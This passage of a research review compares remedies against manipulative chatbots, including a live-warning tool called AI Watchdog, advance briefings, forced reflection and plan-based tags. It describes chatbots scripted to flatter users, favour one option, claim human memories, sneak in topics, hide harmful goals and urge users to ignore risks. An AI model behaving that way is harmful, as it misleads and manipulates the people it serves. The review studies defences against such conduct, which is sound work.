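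Practice may help more than a written warning. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 French pupils, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a question to a chatbot would get a useful answer, checked the answer and revised the question. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on science problems with a chatbot and a suggested question for each problem. Some suggestions left out important details and tended to produce poor answers.

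Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% for the others. The two groups accepted good suggestions at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%, not a significant difference). After using a poor suggestion, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the question had been a good one. This looks more like discernment than general suspicion, but pupils judged only the answers to suggestions they had chosen to use, so the two groups judged different mixtures of answers. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable and 27 workshop pupils missed the test.

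## Advance briefings, live warnings and forced reflection compared in one experiment

People who read a lesson or warning before a chat still have to notice when to apply it. Software that monitors the conversation could detect those moments for them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built such a tool, AI Watchdog, and compared its live warnings with advance briefings, testing each with and without a step that made people write something. The briefings come from research on persuasion and the forced writing from research on deference to cues, so the experiment tests both kinds of remedy on the same conversations.

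### The chats and the dog

The 150 participants, all in the United States, completed two tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They planned a week in Paris, then researched the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. The chatbot sent 28 messages in all. At ten fixed points, hidden instructions told it to use one of five kinds of manipulation, which the researchers call dark patterns:

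- Sycophancy: praising the user's taste or instincts before making a suggestion.
- Brand bias: describing one option warmly and at length, and the alternative in a single plain sentence.
- Anthropomorphisation: claiming a human memory or sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- Sneaking: bringing in a topic the user had not raised as if it followed from the question.
- Harmful generation: encouraging the user to ignore a risk, for example by putting clients' names in the presentation.

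Each of these messages led to a choice. Two choices were between two named options, and in the other eight, people accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion. Compliance is the share of these ten choices in which a person did what the chatbot favoured.

AI Watchdog appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate language model checked every message, and when it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected type and asked the user to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss this warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing the chat. The two briefing groups instead read definitions of the five types of manipulation beforehand, and one of them also drafted a manipulative message. The control group got no help. Each group had 30 people.

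| Group | Compliance | Difference from control | Manipulative messages flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | p = .073 | 10.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 59.3% | p = .073 | 10.7% |
| Live warning | 53.7% | p = .004 | 4.3% |
| Live warning and required reply | 63.0% | p = .147 | 0.7% |

Only the people who saw live warnings they could dismiss differed significantly from the control group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the version that required a reply would work best. The effect was clearest in the choice of hotel, where the chatbot favoured one that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative. Half the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the people who saw dismissible warnings.

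### Did the timing matter?

The experiment is good evidence that the live warning reduced compliance, but only weakly suggests that it worked better than a briefing. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the live warning reduced compliance by between 8 and 28 points and the plain briefing by between 2 and 21. Compliance averaged about 60% across the two groups given a briefing and 58% across the two given live warnings.

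The briefings may therefore have worked too, but in groups too small for the effect to be detected. In two studies with a total of 3,208 participants, Orchinik and Rand found that a short advance warning reduced a chatbot's political influence.

Briefings may still be less effective in a long chat. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* suggests that people find it much harder to apply an inoculation unprompted when manipulative posts are mixed with ordinary ones. In the Watchdog chats, 18 of the 28 messages were meant to be harmless, and briefed users had to pick out the other ten. Even the briefed groups flagged only about one manipulative message in ten.

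### Why the required reply did not help

Adding a required written reply to the warning did not reduce compliance further, as it should have if people had been following the chatbot without thinking. Compliance was 9 points higher with the required reply than with the same warning alone, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .194).

The forced reflection may have come too often and been too easy to complete. The published error rates imply that the dog interrupted each person about 13 times. Any text counted as a reply, so a tired user could type one word and move on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have taken attention people needed to examine the message, or that people used their replies to justify what they already wanted, but they did not test either explanation. On the brand bias choices, the group that had to reply had the highest compliance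 of the five groups.

Forced reflection has done better elsewhere. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations when they used it freely and 39.7% when they also had to reflect. Both groups still often followed its correct recommendations, so reflection seems to have helped students tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The questions had right and wrong answers, so reflection can expose an error, whereas thinking harder about a compliment doesn't show whether the suggestion after it is good.

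We can learn little about forcing functions from the drafting exercise, because people did it before the chat and it didn't interrupt any decision. It was closer to the activities that researchers have added to inoculations, and it made almost no difference in this experiment.

### What compliance measures

People can follow a steered suggestion without accepting a wrong answer. Someone who chose the worse hotel or shared clients' names made a mistake by most standards, but a chatbot that flatters a user or pretends to remember a bakery may still recommend a good one. People flagged anthropomorphisation more than any other type (14.0%) and still took 73.3% of the suggestions that came with it, which may have been sensible.

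The compliance figures also cover only the steered choices. A person who rejected all advice after the first few warnings would have scored as well protected, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants had little reason to check the advice because none of them had to pay for the hotel or give the presentation.

On the last choice in each task, 18% of answers were missing, and the researchers counted these as refusals. If one group left more blanks than another, its compliance would look lower than it was. The manipulation also did not always appear as planned. The two lead authors independently read 150 of the chatbot's messages, including 51 that were supposed to be manipulative. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51, but they agreed on only 40. All five groups had the same script, so failed manipulations probably made the differences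 between groups smaller.

### Is a live warning a cue or an argument?

The content of a single message triggers a live warning about that message. Suppose the dog barks at the description of the hotel. One user treats the bark as a reason to distrust the message and picks the other hotel without rereading. She has deferred to a cue, this time from the dog. Another user reads the words "brand bias", goes back, sees that one hotel got several sentences and the other got one, and looks up the ratings. He has examined the case for the hotel and found it weak. The experiment would count both users as successes, and compliance alone doesn't show which of them examined the case.

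Of the remedies discussed so far, a confidence mark that varies from answer to answer is the most similar to the dog. But the mark is supposed to follow the chance of error, while the dog mostly reacts to how a message tries to influence the user. The classifier's definitions did include stating false information as fact, but a wrong answer in neutral wording, like the one about the canoe, would set off the warning only if the classifier could detect the physics error.

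An experimenter could separate the two routes by making the dog bark at some harmless messages. People who defer to the bark would reject the good suggestions in those messages, while people who reread the messages would find nothing wrong and accept the suggestions. Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Feeling the Facts*, with 34 people who watched videos while wearing a smartwatch. The watch vibrated at false claims and briefly displayed a reason, such as that many chocolate bars do contain nuts. The alerts made people better at telling true claims from false ones and led them to check more. But when the watch flagged a true claim or missed a false one, people tended to make the same error. A live warning can therefore reduce deference to one system by getting people to defer to the warning instead.

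### False alarms

The detector's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. In the group with dismissible warnings, the classifier flagged about 87% of the scripted manipulations and about 23% of the other messages. Judged against the script, nearly a third of its flags were false. The human readers found manipulation in only 2% of the messages scripted as harmless, so few of the flags on those messages can have been right.

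Manipulation was also unusually common in these chats. If only 5 messages in 100 were manipulative, the same classifier would catch 4 or 5 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six would be mistaken. Users would turn down a lot of good advice if they heeded every alarm, but they would lose the protection if they learned to ignore them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated security warnings.

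Subtler manipulation is harder to detect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried a classifier for their own live-warning tool and abandoned it. They measured agreement with kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 between two human readers, and 0.01 to 0.11 between the classifier and those readers. The two readers in the Watchdog experiment had reached 0.78, probably because its script asked for fairly obvious manipulation.

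### A larger trial with perfect information

Smith and colleagues solved the detection problem by having the manipulative chatbot plan each message before writing it, then basing the warnings on those plans. No outside company could do this with someone else's chatbot, so the results show what live warnings might achieve if detection were nearly perfect.

In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing the person towards risky financial decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. They could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the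 tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. This 12-point difference is one of the largest effects of any warning discussed so far (confidence interval about 8 to 16).

The tool combined several remedies. The notice forewarned people, revealing the hidden goal discredited the source, and the highlighted phrases exposed the content. Smith and colleagues tested them only as a package, so the result doesn't show which remedy caused it. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, which fits an effect on how people saw the source. Their messages also fit an effect on how they saw the content. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of messages, questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, and offered no resistance in about 40%. But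 the researchers did not classify messages from the group without warnings, so the warnings may not have caused the arguing.

Every chatbot in this trial was manipulative, so it did not measure discernment either.

### Comparing a source label with a disclosure of intent

Few other experiments compare the two families of remedy directly. The large experiment that comes closest is the British trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which quoting the chatbot's instructions halved its influence and an AI label did not reduce it. The trial was precise enough to rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. However, the quoted instructions are also information about the source, and they contain no argument against the policy. People who read them rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, so they may have resisted because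 they thought less of the campaign.

### Resistance without recognition

In the Watchdog experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, although they could flag any message at any time. Participants later rated how present dark patterns had been on a seven-point scale, and group averages ranged from 3.1 to 3.6, with no significant differences. The group with dismissible warnings, the only one whose compliance had clearly fallen, gave the lowest average rating.

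Flags are a poor measure for people who had the dog, because it had already marked the messages for them. The ratings are more puzzling, because people who had seen about 13 alarms reported no more manipulation than people who had seen none. They may have doubted the alarms and declined the suggestions to be safe. With 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate rise in awareness.

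Other experiments found different combinations of recognition and resistance.

| Remedy | Change in recognition | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Live warning (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | No significant change | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | No significant change |
| Quoted instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Awareness of persuasion rose by 0.7 points out of 7 | Attitude change fell from 13.1 to 6.3 points |
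| Live tags and explanations (Smith and colleagues) | Perceived bias rose from 4.3 to 5.6 out of 7 | Belief change fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |

Both remedies that revealed a hidden aim changed recognition and influence together, while the bookshop labels clearly changed only recognition.

In the Watchdog experiment, people who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages (r = .19) but followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else (r = −.07). Those who trusted AI more followed it more (r = .22). This is slight evidence of deference, since trust should matter more than skill at judging content if people are deferring. But the correlations are weak, and the researchers measured trust only afterwards, so following the chatbot's advice may have raised it.
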